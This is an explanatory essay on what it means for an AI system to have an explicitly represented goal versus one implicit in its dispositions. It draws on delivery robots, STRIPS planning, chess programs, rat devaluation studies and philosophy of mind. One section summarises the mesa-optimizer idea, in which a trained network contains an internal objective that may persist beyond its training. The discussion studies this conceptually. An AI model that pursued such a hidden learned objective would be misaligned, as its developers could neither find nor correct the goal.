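# Explicitly Represented Goals and Goals Implicit in a System's Dispositions

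## What does it mean to say that a system has a goal?

Researchers in artificial intelligence use "goal" in two senses. In the first, a system has a goal if something inside it represents an outcome and steers what the system does, as the address typed into a car's navigation unit steers its directions. In the second, a system has a goal if it reliably brings about an outcome, whatever its internal workings. Everyday talk about people rarely needs the distinction, because someone who keeps heading for the station usually has the station in mind. But an engineer can build a machine that has a goal only in the second sense, and when a machine's behaviour comes from training, its makers may not know whether it has one in the first. Philosophers have long had a similar debate about belief and desire, and the two main accounts of goals come from that debate.

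### Three delivery robots

A delivery robot works in a storeroom whose floor is a ten-by-ten grid of cells. At each step it moves one cell north, south, east or west, or stays where it is. It carries parcels to a loading dock in cell (8, 3), the eighth column from the west and the third row from the south. Three teams of engineers each build the robot in a different way.

Robot A has a map of the floor and stores the coordinates (8, 3) in memory. It searches the map for the shortest route to those coordinates, then follows it.

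Robot B has a table with one move for each of the 100 cells, such as east in (2, 3) and south in (8, 7). Its engineers worked out the best moves beforehand and stored only those moves, so the table contains no reference to the dock.

Robot C is a neural network. During training, its engineers rewarded it for reaching the dock, and it now does so every time. Nobody yet knows how it works internally.

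Starting from the south-west corner, each of the three robots reaches the dock in nine moves, seven east and two north. An observer could not tell them apart. The differences appear if the company moves the dock to (2, 9). A technician overwrites two numbers in Robot A, and it uses the same map and the same search to reach the new location. Robot B keeps delivering to the old location, now an empty patch of floor, until someone works out a new table. Nobody knows whether Robot C has two such numbers to overwrite.

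*Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter by Russell and Norvig (1995), draws this comparison with taxis. A taxi that runs on fixed rules for when to turn can serve only one destination, because "the designer has precomputed the correct action." A taxi with an explicit goal needs only a new address to go somewhere else, and if rain weakens its brakes, it can update that one fact and adjust its driving in every situation where braking matters. Robot B is feasible only because its world is tiny. Russell and Norvig estimate that the equivalent table for chess would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries.

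### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule, however implemented, that fixes what a system does in each situation. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the history h of what the system has observed and done so far, and the task g. A policy may be a lookup table or may involve an extensive search, as Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto note in *The Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the first chapter of their textbook. Robots A and B can therefore have the same policy for deliveries to (8, 3), even though Robot A takes g as an input when it runs and Robot B's engineers fixed g before writing its table. Robot B has a *compiled policy*, which is worked out in advance for a fixed goal and stored without the goal or the reasoning that produced it.

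The content of a *goal* is an outcome. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal as a set of desired states (which may include the system's own actions) together with a time condition such as "next" or "eventually". The robots' goal is then "eventually, be in cell (8, 3)". This definition covers what a goal consists of, but not what it takes for a system to have one. A definition on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, is meant to cover both by calling a goal a world-state that an agent tries to achieve, but the dispute is then about what counts as trying.

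An *objective function* gives a score to behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, the score is usually the expected total reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍T−1₎]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and T is the number of steps. If every move before the dock costs one point, each robot scores −9 from the south-west corner. The score belongs to whoever is judging or training the robot. Robot B earns its −9 with no trace of a reward anywhere in it, and Russell and Norvig remark in a footnote that the goals in a design brief need not be represented within the agent at all.

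Confusing the objective with the goal makes compatible claims appear contradictory. Sutton and Barto write that all reinforcement learning agents have explicit goals, while the Alignment Forum's definition gives simple reinforcement learning agents as its example of systems whose goal-directedness may be only implicit. Both statements are defensible because Sutton and Barto place the goal in the reward signal, which comes from outside the agent, and the Alignment Forum's definition concerns what the agent itself contains.

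Training explains how the two can differ. A neural network consists of simple units connected by weights, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. In training by reward, the network tries out moves, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that moves followed by more reward become more likely. The engineers then freeze the weights, and the robot operates without any reward. Because the algorithm selects weights based on the robot's behaviour, any internal arrangement that gets parcels to the dock could in principle remain after training.

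A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and affects how the system operates because it stands for that thing. The coordinates in Robot A's memory stand for the dock and set the robot's route. This makes them a *goal representation*, which is an internal state that stands for an outcome and guides behaviour toward it. A sticker on Robot B's casing that reads "(8, 3)" also stands for the dock, but it isn't a representation in this sense because it has no effect on what the robot does.

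A *disposition* is a fact about what a thing would do under given conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses the example of salt, which is disposed to dissolve in water even while it sits dry in the jar. Robot B, switched off in a cupboard, is still disposed to go to (8, 3).

### Two accounts of having a goal

On the representational account, a system has a goal when it contains a goal representation. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) states the more general philosophical view that to desire that P is to have an internal representation with P as its content and with the right causal powers. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) adds that goal representations combine with knowledge of the world and with one another to organise behaviour. On this account, Robot A has a goal and Robot B does not. Robot C may or may not have one,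 and we cannot find out just by watching it drive to the dock more times.

On the dispositional account, a system has a goal when it tends to bring about an outcome across varied circumstances, even if nothing inside it represents that outcome. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version for desire, on which to desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true. All three robots have the goal of reaching the dock on this account, because each gets there from any of the other 99 cells, even if someone picks it up halfway and puts it down elsewhere. A hundred trial runs on a clear floor are enough to establish that Robot C has this goal.

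No part of Robot B's table represents the dock in a way that the rest of the machine uses, though a clever reader could work out the destination from the table as a whole. One might object that the entry for (8, 3) represents the dock, since it is the only one that reads "stay". But if a technician swapped that entry with the one for (2, 9), the other 98 entries would still direct the robot to (8, 3), where it would now repeatedly leave the dock and return.

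The dispositional account also has trouble with some cases. A woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she does not want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that many philosophers answer this objection by adding belief to the account, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* will bring it about. This version is hard to apply to Robot B, which has no obvious beliefs about where its moves lead, although Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that on a view like Stalnaker's even a simple reinforcement learning agent could count as having them. The phrase "across varied circumstances" also helps exclude the stutter, without mentioning belief, because a woman who is prevented from stuttering does not look for another way to do it. By that standard Robot B has a goal, but pursues it successfully in fewer circumstances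 than Robot A. Robot B corrects for being moved, but if someone leaves a crate in (5, 3), it will roll up to the crate from the west and push east until its battery dies, while Robot A will go around the crate once its map shows it.

So what is inside a system affects how robust its dispositions are, and its behaviour can be evidence about what is inside. Psychologists rely on this when they move the water in a maze that a rat has learned. Abel and Ho explain that if the rat soon stops going to the old spot, researchers take that as evidence of a goal representation, and if it keeps going, they attribute the behaviour to habit, which is all that Robot B has.

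The two sides can agree on every such experiment and still differ over what makes it true that a system has a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief imagines Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to credit Rudolfo with beliefs before anyone knows what is in his head, and Daniel Dennett, whose view was closely related to dispositionalism, was willing to say the same of a good enough chess program. Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, objects that the representational view "overcommits on cognitive architecture". Defenders of that view reply that goals combine in a way that behaviours do not. Abel and Ho describe a rat that can collect a large cheese and a blue one on the way, or the large cheese and a pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the large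 cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals before working out a route.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can determine exactly what a system's goal is. A mouse in a maze might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Similarly, "reach (8, 3)" and "reach (8, 3) by a shortest route" fit Robot B's clear-floor behaviour equally well. Inspecting Robot A's memory does not fully settle what its goal is, because someone still has to decide whether the numbers there stand for a cell or for the dock that happens to be in it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems stronger than the example supports, because an observer who cannot choose between the two descriptions of Robot B still knows where the parcel will end up.

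### Representing the world and representing a goal

A *world model* is internal information that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. Zhu calls the meaning of the term "surprisingly ambiguous", since researchers also apply it to video generators and learned simulators. Robot A's map is a world model in the narrower sense, because the robot can use it to compute that going east from (2, 3) leads to (3, 3). The map does not rank the cells.

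Robot A also records its present position, in the same format as its destination. Suppose the position record is (2, 3) but the robot is actually in (4, 3). The record is wrong, and the software should correct it. The destination record is (8, 3), and the robot is not there either, but this record is not wrong, and the robot should move. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. Beliefs ought to match the world, while a desire is not mistaken just because the world fails to match it. The two pairs of numbers look alike in memory, and we can tell which is the goal only from how the rest of the machine uses them.

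A system can represent the world without representing a goal. Russell and Norvig describe a rule-following taxi that tracks cars it cannot currently see and stores information about how traffic moves and what its own steering does, but has no stored destination. Conversely, a thermostat stores a target temperature but cannot predict anything.

Richens and colleagues relate goal, policy and world model so that any two help to determine the third. A planner takes a model and a goal and produces a policy. An observer with Robot B's table and a map of the floor can infer the goal by following the moves. Their theorem concerns the third case, inferring the model from the policy and goals. If an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its responses to those goals determine an approximate model of its environment. The model's error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n, where δ is the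 agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent and n is the number of sub-goals it can chain together. The theorem does not cover Robot B, which serves only one destination. It also does not show that a capable agent has a goal of its own, because the agents it covers receive each goal as an input.

The distinction matters for interpreting evidence from real networks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a fairly close counterpart to Robot C, a language model that receives a grid as text, with the goal square marked, and walks to that square one move at a time. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small models that read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered the goal square's location to within about two cells on average. But a network that had only encoded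 the grid would hold that information too. Showing that the information works as a goal requires changing it and seeing the moves change. Arghal and colleagues tried this, but altering a single layer of the network at the positions their probes read did not work, and they leave the causal question open.

### "This AI has no goals"

The sentence "this AI has no goals" can mean that the system stores no goal or that it pursues none. Robot B stores no goal but does pursue one. Someone who takes the sentence to mean that Robot B pursues no goal might expect a parcel left on it to stay there, but the robot will take the parcel to the dock.

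Only the second claim is directly about behaviour. Inferring it from the first requires a further premise, for instance that a system without a stored goal is too rigid to pursue much of anything. The crate example makes that premise plausible for a table of 100 moves. Whether it holds for a large trained network is an empirical question that bears on proposals for *tool AI*, systems meant to supply information or plans on request while having no aims of their own. The abstract of *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* distinguishes the "mere appearance of goals" from mechanisms that store goal information, and links the difference to safety. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to find the goal and edit it, but "mere appearance" understates the danger to somebody standing between Robot B and the dock.

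## When is a goal explicitly represented?

An engineer who wants to edit a robot's goal must first know what would count as finding it. Classical planning programs are the easiest case, because their designers wrote the goal as a separate item that the program reads as it runs.

### A planner, step by step

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planner for a robot that moves around rooms and pushes objects. The planner starts from a list of facts written in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations. In the worked example, the facts are that the robot is at place a, object B is at place b, and object C is at place c.

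The planner also has descriptions of the robot's actions. Each description gives the action's preconditions, the facts it makes false (the delete list), and the facts it makes true (the add list). The robot can push an object from x to y only if both are at x. The planner then deletes those two facts and adds that both are at y. Facts on neither list stay the same. This saves a great deal of work, since an earlier planner needed separate axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as the position of a box when the robot drives past it.

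The last ingredient is the goal condition. In the example, B must be at place k and C must be somewhere other than c.

The planner first runs a goal test, in which a theorem prover tries to prove the goal condition from the current facts. The proof fails, and the planner uses what is left of it as a measure of the difference between the current facts and the goal. It then looks for an action whose add list would reduce that difference, and finds "push". But the robot can't push C until it is at c, so the planner puts that precondition ahead of the main goal in its list. The robot can meet the precondition by going from a to c. The planner next adds an action that pushes C away from c, leaving the destination open because the goal condition doesn't specify one. The robot then has to be at b to push B, so the planner fills in b as the destination for C. The finished plan has three actions: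 go to c, push C to b, push B to k.

Nothing in the room has moved yet, because applying an action during planning changes only the planner's list of facts. Separate routines drive the wheels once the plan is complete.

The planner therefore uses the goal condition both to decide when to stop and, through the difference, to determine which actions to consider. Because the theorem prover works by contradiction, the planner stores the goal's negation. The stored formula, read as an ordinary statement, amounts to "B is not at k, or C is at c", which is the opposite of what the robot is supposed to achieve. It represents the goal because of how the planner uses it.

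### Robot A's problem

Robot A's delivery problem fits the same format:

```
Facts     Robot(1,1)
          Free(1,1), Free(1,2), ... , Free(10,10)

Action    East(x,y)
  needs     Robot(x,y), Free(x+1,y)
  deletes   Robot(x,y)
  adds      Robot(x+1,y)
          (North, South and West follow the same pattern)

Goal      Robot(8,3)
```

A very simple search can solve it:

```
plan(facts, actions, goal):
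    queue = [(facts, no steps)]
    while the queue is not empty:
        take the first (state, steps) from the queue
        if state contains goal: return steps
        for each action whose needs are in state:
            new = state, minus its deletes, plus its adds
            if new has not come up before:
                add (new, steps + action) to the end of the queue
```

This code checks states in order of distance from the start. It goes through the 45 cells at most eight moves from the south-west corner, then reaches the ten cells nine moves away, which form a diagonal from (10, 1) to (1, 10). When it gets to (8, 3), which is on that diagonal, the goal test succeeds and the code returns a route.

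We can replace `Robot(8,3)` with `Robot(2,9)` without changing any fact or line of code. The new cell is also nine moves from the corner, one east and eight north, so the code goes through the same 45 cells in the same order and reaches the same diagonal, but stops at a different cell on it.

By contrast, changing a fact, for example deleting `Free(5,3)` to record that the crate is there, may alter the route but not the destination.

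Nilsson and Fikes rejected this kind of blind forward search for their own robot because, with so many possible actions, it would have generated an impractically large tree of states. Their planner uses the goal to guide the search from the first step, while the short version above uses it only to determine when to stop. In both versions, changing the goal is enough to send the robot somewhere else.

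### A neural network that takes a goal as input

A neural network can have the same arrangement without doing any planning. Researchers call its policy *goal-conditioned* and write it as π(a | s, g), where s is the current state and g is the goal. For the storeroom, the network would receive four numbers, two for the robot's position and two for the dock's. During training, the engineers choose a new dock at random for each run and reward the network for reaching it. The best move from (5, 5) then depends on where the dock is, so the network can't score well unless the last two numbers affect its moves. After the engineers finish training and freeze the weights, someone can enter 2 and 9 for the dock's position and the robot will drive to (2, 9).

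The network may do this without ever comparing routes. A table with 10,000 entries, one for each combination of 100 positions and 100 docks, would produce the same behavior on a clear floor. Good routes were found beforehand, as they were for Robot B, but this time the destination was left open.

Calling an input "the goal" doesn't guarantee that it works as one. If the engineers had used the same dock in every run, the network could have received full reward even if the last two numbers had as little effect as the sticker on Robot B's casing. If they had used docks only in the eastern half of the room, the network might drive correctly to any dock there but do something useless when given (2, 9).

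### What makes it a slot

A *goal slot* is a goal representation separate enough from the rest of the system that changing its content makes the same machinery pursue a different outcome. Robot A and the goal-conditioned network both have one. In each, the goal is present while the system runs and affects what the system chooses.

A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. For instance, the network trained with a single dock receives a goal at run time but may not use it.

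A more instructive case is a robot that stores, for every cell, the number of moves from there to the dock. It always steps to the neighbouring cell with the lowest number and stops when it reaches a zero, which marks the dock. With the signs reversed, these numbers are a simple version of a value function in reinforcement learning. The robot can reasonably be said to represent its goal, because the numbers are present at run time and determine each move. But it has no single slot that holds the goal. If the dock moves from (8, 3) to (2, 9), 83 of the 100 numbers have to change. If a technician moves only the zero, then from almost anywhere on the floor the robot still heads for the old dock, where it moves back and forth among the cells numbered 1 and 2.

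A system doesn't need much intelligence to have a slot. A thermostat has one, because turning the dial makes the same circuit pursue a different temperature. A sophisticated system might lack a slot and instead spread its goal across its weights, the way the last robot spreads the dock across its table. Whether training tends to produce slots or spread-out goals is an empirical question.

### How explicit is explicit?

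"Explicit" is harder to define than these examples suggest. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposed that information is explicit for a system if the system can use it in constant time, meaning that the number of steps doesn't grow with the size of the problem. A reader can get the number from the numeral "5" immediately. "The fifth root of 3,125" refers to the same number but takes some calculation, and "the 17th root of 762,939,453,125" takes more. The amount of work also depends on the reader, because someone who has memorised the powers of five can recall the answer instead of calculating it.

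By this test, the dock is explicit in Robot A, which reads two numbers however large the storeroom is. It is at best implicit in Robot B's table. Working out the dock's location by following the table's moves takes up to 14 steps from the north-west corner, and would take more in a bigger room. Robot B can't do this calculation itself.

The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley replied that the constant-time test is much too strict. Longer sentences generally take longer to understand, so the test would rule out almost every sentence of ordinary language. Yet "take this parcel to the dock" seems about as explicit as an instruction can be. Kirsh, in contrast, cites the grammatical sentence "Police police police police police", which hardly anyone can follow at first sight. This shows that putting something into words needn't make it explicit, but not that ordinary instructions aren't explicit.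 Hadley also denied that everyday use of "explicit" and "implicit" is as confused as Kirsh had argued, and offered definitions meant to preserve most of that use.

The planner described above gives Hadley some support. It uses its goal by trying to prove it, and proofs can take so long that Nilsson and Fikes had to limit the theorem prover's effort. If explicit goals have to be usable in constant time, one of the standard examples of an explicit goal does not qualify. A defender of Kirsh could answer that reading the formula is quick and only checking it is slow. But the test would then concern how easily a system can read a goal, which may not be what an engineer most wants to know.

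A system can be easy to redirect even when its goal is hard to read, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose Robot A stores its destination as "the free cell nearest the north door". It has to search its map to find that cell, and the search takes longer on a larger map, so the cell is implicit by Kirsh's standard. Yet changing "north" to "south" redirects the robot at once. The sticker on Robot B is readable at a glance, but changing it does nothing. The swap is the more useful test for anyone trying to control a system.

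Psychologists also use "explicit" in a different sense, for knowledge that a person can consciously report. In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner points out that most of the information the visual system processes can never become conscious, and he separates representations *in* a system from representations *for* it. Robot A represents its goal explicitly even though it can't report anything.

### Optimizers, bottle caps and brains

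*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A trained network that meets this definition is a *mesa-optimizer*.

Hubinger and colleagues stress that the definition concerns a system's internal structure, and that behaviour alone can't settle whether it applies. If behaviour were enough, they observe, even a bottle cap would have an objective, namely to behave like a bottle cap. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. The person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, Robot B isn't an optimizer, but its engineers are. Robot A is an optimizer, and nobody knows whether Robot C is.

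An optimizer must search as well as have a goal slot. The thermostat and the 10,000-entry table have goal slots but don't search, so they aren't optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues care about search because a system that computes its actions from an objective should keep pursuing that objective in situations its training never covered. They assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

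The AI researcher Richard Ngo considers the definition a promising start, but asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The question is awkward for Hubinger and colleagues because people are one of their main examples of optimizers. They compare training to evolution, which produced plants that follow built-in heuristics and humans who optimize, and they refer to "the objective function stored in the human brain". Nobody has found anything in a brain that is as easy to read and overwrite as Robot A's two coordinates. Either people pursue goals without an explicit objective, in which case one of the best examples of an optimizer fails the definition, or "explicit" must cover something much less tidy than those coordinates.

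Ngo also objects that the definition groups human planners with gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network by making many small improvements to its weights. He prefers to describe agency through several abilities that come in degrees, such as planning ahead and judging options by their consequences. He has acknowledged that his account still relies on a system representing the values of its choices, and that he isn't sure how much of an improvement this is.

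Behavior can provide some evidence that a goal is explicitly represented, even if we don't know what a goal looks like in the brain. If an animal acts because of a stored representation of an outcome, changing how much it wants that outcome should change the action, even without further training on the action.

### What rats do when the food turns bad

Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested this with hungry rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe the procedure in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. The rats learned to press a lever for one of two foods, sugar pellets or grain pellets, while the other arrived regardless of what they did. After training, the experimenters removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the food they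 had earned, and for the others it was the free food. The experimenters then put the lever back and counted presses.

No food arrived during the test. If it had, the rats could have learned then that pressing now produced something disgusting. Without food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces, say, sugar, and that sugar is no longer worth having.

The rats made averse to the food they had earned by pressing the lever pressed it less than the rats made averse to the free food. Illness itself can't explain the difference, since both groups had been ill. A weaker aversion to the free food can't explain it either, because Adams and Dickinson confirmed in later tests that the two aversions were about equally strong.

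A rival theory held that food strengthens a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. Like an entry in Robot B's table, such a link doesn't represent the food. Making the food repulsive away from the lever would leave the link intact, so if the theory were right, the rats would have kept pressing. They didn't, so some representation of the food must have been affecting their behaviour.

Longer training can reverse the result. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, recounts a 1982 study in which Adams let rats earn either 100 or 500 food rewards before giving some of them an aversion to the food. After 100 rewards, the rats with the aversion pressed the lever less than the rats without it. After 500, they pressed about as much. The overtrained rats had acquired the aversion too, since their pressing dropped once the lever began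 delivering the food again. Until then, they had kept pressing for food they would have refused to eat, because pressing had become a habit, like Robot B's deliveries.

Repetition isn't the whole cause, however. In another of Adams's experiments, rats made as many presses as the 500-reward group but earned only 100 rewards. Those that did all this in two days remained sensitive to devaluation, while those that spread it over ten days did not. The payment scheme matters as well. On a *ratio schedule* each press has a fixed chance n of producing food, so the rate of food is Y = nB, where B is the rate of pressing, and pressing twice as fast earns twice as much. On an *interval schedule* food becomes available only after some time has passed. A common formula for this is

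Y = B / (tB + a)

where t is the length of the interval and a is a constant that depends on the experiment. However fast the rat presses, Y can't exceed 1/t. Rats trained on ratio schedules stay sensitive to devaluation more readily than rats trained on interval schedules, even when experimenters match how often food arrives. Perez and Dickinson take this as evidence that goal-directed pressing depends on how closely a rat's rate of pressing has tracked its rate of reward.

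Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, favours an attentional explanation. In his group's experiments, rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing. They were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can be enough to produce a habit when rats press freely without a tone. The rats earned food in only about half of the tones. When every tone brought food, habits formed. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes fully predictable.

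Overtraining may produce habits less reliably than the 1982 study suggests. Nelson cites experiments in which rats trained on several actions and rewards stayed sensitive to devaluation despite long practice. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits experimentally in people. So practice can turn goal-directed behaviour into habit, but practice alone doesn't guarantee it.

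The change can also be undone. Nelson describes overtrained rats that became sensitive to devaluation again when experimenters inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Bouton concludes that learning a habit suppresses goal-directed control without erasing it. An overtrained rat therefore seems to retain a representation of the food that doesn't guide its pressing. Someone who found that representation in the rat's brain and did no further experiments could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was guiding the pressing.

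These experiments answer part of Ngo's question by showing that some animal behaviour depends on a represented outcome, and that similar-looking behaviour in the same animal may not. They don't show what format the representation has, or whether anyone could swap one outcome for another as easily as in Robot A.

### What a goal representation adds

The rats that pressed less had changed their behaviour without any further training at the lever, which is one advantage of representing a goal. A second is the one that Abel and Ho illustrate with their two small cheeses, that goals combine in a way that behaviours do not. In symbols,

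π\*(A) ⊕ π\*(B) ≠ π\*(A ⊕ B)

where π\*(A) is the best behaviour for goal A and ⊕ stands for combination.

For example, suppose the rat is ten metres from the large cheese. Halfway there, a blue cheese lies two metres to the left of the direct line and a pink one two metres to the right. Goal A is to get the large cheese and the blue one, and its best route bends left and is about 10.8 metres long. Goal B is to get the large cheese and the pink one, and its best route is the mirror image. The average of the two routes is the direct line, so a rat that follows it walks ten metres and gets only the large cheese.

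Combining the goals first gives a list of three cheeses. The shortest route that collects them all goes to the blue cheese, then the pink one, then the large one, and is about 14.8 metres long. The four-metre stretch from blue to pink is not part of either original route, so averaging those routes or choosing between them can't produce it. Tossing a coin to pick one of the original routes gets two of the three cheeses. Following route A to its end and then going back for the pink cheese gets all three, but the trip is about 16.2 metres.

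A planner handles this without any added mechanism. If A is the condition `Has(large), Has(blue)` and B is `Has(large), Has(pink)`, the combined goal is `Has(large), Has(blue), Has(pink)`, and the same search finds the crossing.

This trip doesn't prove that the rat combines goals, because a table compiled for exactly these three cheeses would produce the same path. Success on combinations the rat has never met is better evidence. With ten optional cheeses there are 1,024 possible lists. A system that stores a separate behaviour for each list needs 1,024 behaviours, while a system that represents goals needs to represent ten cheeses and combine them. Abel and Ho don't claim that the ability to combine is necessary and sufficient for being a goal.

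The format in which a system represents a goal affects what the system can do. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" require much the same behaviour, but the second is a better starting point for planning, since it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

Some formats can't express certain goals. Abel and Ho restate an earlier theorem about rewards that depend only on the most recent state. According to the theorem, in any standard finite environment there is at least one way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that such rewards can't express.

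For example, suppose a robot comes to two forks in turn and goes left or right at each. Its engineers want it to take the same side both times and don't care which, but they can reward each turn only according to the fork and the direction. The rewards for left and right are l₁ and r₁ at the first fork, and l₂ and r₂ at the second. The acceptable policies earn l₁ + l₂ and r₁ + r₂, and the unacceptable ones earn l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + l₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the two acceptable policies can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. The engineers therefore can't represent the goal "same side both times" with these four rewards alone. They could represent it by having the robot record its first turn, or by using a goal language that can refer to past moves.

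## How can a goal exist only in a system's dispositions?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The complaint was also useful to opponents, who could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing stored in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early."

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, starts from this story and asks what could make the programmer's remark true. He sets aside the uninteresting possibility that the program has a rule for bringing out whichever piece it currently rates highest, and that in the opening this rule creates the goal "deploy the queen" while the program runs. Such a program would still have a goal representation, even though nobody typed it in. Cummins assumes that no such representation ever appears, and looks for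 other ways the queen could end up in the middle of the board.

### Three ways to bring out a queen

The tendency to bring the queen out early could lie in the order in which the program does things. Cummins gives the example of a program that diagnoses faulty circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. Once it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, although no entry in its memory records this. A chess program might similarly consider its lowest-rated pieces first, and turn to the queen only when no lesser piece has an acceptable move. Even though the queen comes last, this order can bring it out much too soon if the programmer designed the scoring of moves with the later stages of the game in mind and gave a lot of weight to aggression. Pawns and knights have few aggressive moves early on, so the program keeps rejecting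 their moves and turns to the queen.

The tendency to deploy the queen early could also arise from the interaction between the program and its opponents. Suppose a program has mediocre tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents frustrate those tactics in much the same way each time, until only the queen can protect the program's knights. Cummins likens this to directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". The directions will get a visitor to his house, but nobody could work out the address from them without a map or a drive through the streets. He remarks that in this case early queen deployment is really the opponent's goal.

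The program could instead contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". The computer carries out the instruction without representing it, much as Robot B moves east in (2, 3).

All three programs lose their queens in similar ways but need different repairs. A programmer could fix the badly ordered program by making its scoring depend on the stage of the game. The program with poor tactics would keep its queen at home against weak opponents without any repair. Only the program with the explicit instruction has a single line that a programmer could delete to fix it.

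### Why executing a rule is not believing it

Cummins denies that even the last program, which looks like the best candidate, thinks that it should get its queen out early. On his view, a belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand can meet these conditions, but its instruction about the queen doesn't, because the program runs the instruction without having access to it. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled without knowing any rule about stretching.

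The instruction is stored on the computer's disk, where anyone can read it, but Cummins argues that the disk file is a representation for the interpreter, the separate software that runs the chess program, and not for the chess program itself. If engineers built the same program directly into a circuit, even that representation would disappear, and the program would still bring out its queen.

In his example of a broken appliance, a novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and infers that it is worth checking the plug. An expert has a rule, "if it doesn't start, check the plug", and needs no inference. The expert is faster, but the novice's belief has other uses. Somebody who wanted to stop a child from starting the blender could use that belief to work out that they should pull the plug, whereas the expert's rule applies only to appliances that won't start.

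Cummins still thinks it right to describe the chess program by the information in its instructions, but he denies that the program believes this information. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler 2000) reports the reply of Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the representational account. Fodor accepted that people ascribe beliefs and desires where no matching representation exists, but held that these are not the core cases. People once called a whole range of liquids "water", and then chemists discovered that H₂O was responsible for the properties people cared about. Impure samples now count as water only in a derivative sense. Similarly, Fodor thought that an ascribed desire explains behaviour only if an internal state with that content helps to cause it. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He also pointed out that the planets move in accordance with Kepler's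 laws without knowing them.

Fodor's reply doesn't affect the chess opponent's prediction, since the queen comes out whether or not the ascription counts as an explanation. The reply matters more to someone who plans to change the program and needs to know what will happen next. The remark about the queen is true, but that person can't use it to decide which of the three repairs to make.

Chandler suggests that the program has a tacit desire, not a tacit belief. On his proposal, an organism tacitly desires an outcome if one of its traits has the function of producing that outcome and no internal state acting as a desire triggers that trait. A certain fungus strangles roundworms that rub against it, and we can say it wants to kill the worm even though nothing in the fungus represents a dead worm. Planets have no functions, so they have no tacit desires. The queen is an awkward example for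 this account because in two of Cummins's three versions nobody designed the program to bring the queen out, and the programmer in Dennett's story was describing a flaw. The proposal fits Robot C better, because Robot C's training kept whatever got parcels to the dock.

The queen case is also a rather weak example of a dispositional goal, because a system with such a goal must bring about an outcome across varied circumstances. If pawns blocked the queen's way out, a player who wanted it out would move one of them. The badly ordered program would do so only if the move scored well for some other reason. It habitually moves its queen early, which an opponent can exploit, but it doesn't overcome obstacles to doing so.

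### The intentional stance

Dennett proposed a general account of ascribing goals to systems in *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971). He described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. The *physical stance* uses the state of the machine and the laws of nature. This is far too laborious for predicting a chess move, but it is the right approach if the computer is standing in flood water. The *design stance* uses the program and the assumption that every part works as designed. The *intentional stance* involves ascribing goals and information to the computer, working out the most rational move given both, and predicting that move.

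Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to treat the computer like an intelligent human player. Anyone could decline to take this intentional stance, he added, but they would then lose to the computer. He thought that speaking of the computer's "goal-specifications" instead of its desires made no difference to predicting its moves. He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, so the question of whether it really has them doesn't arise.

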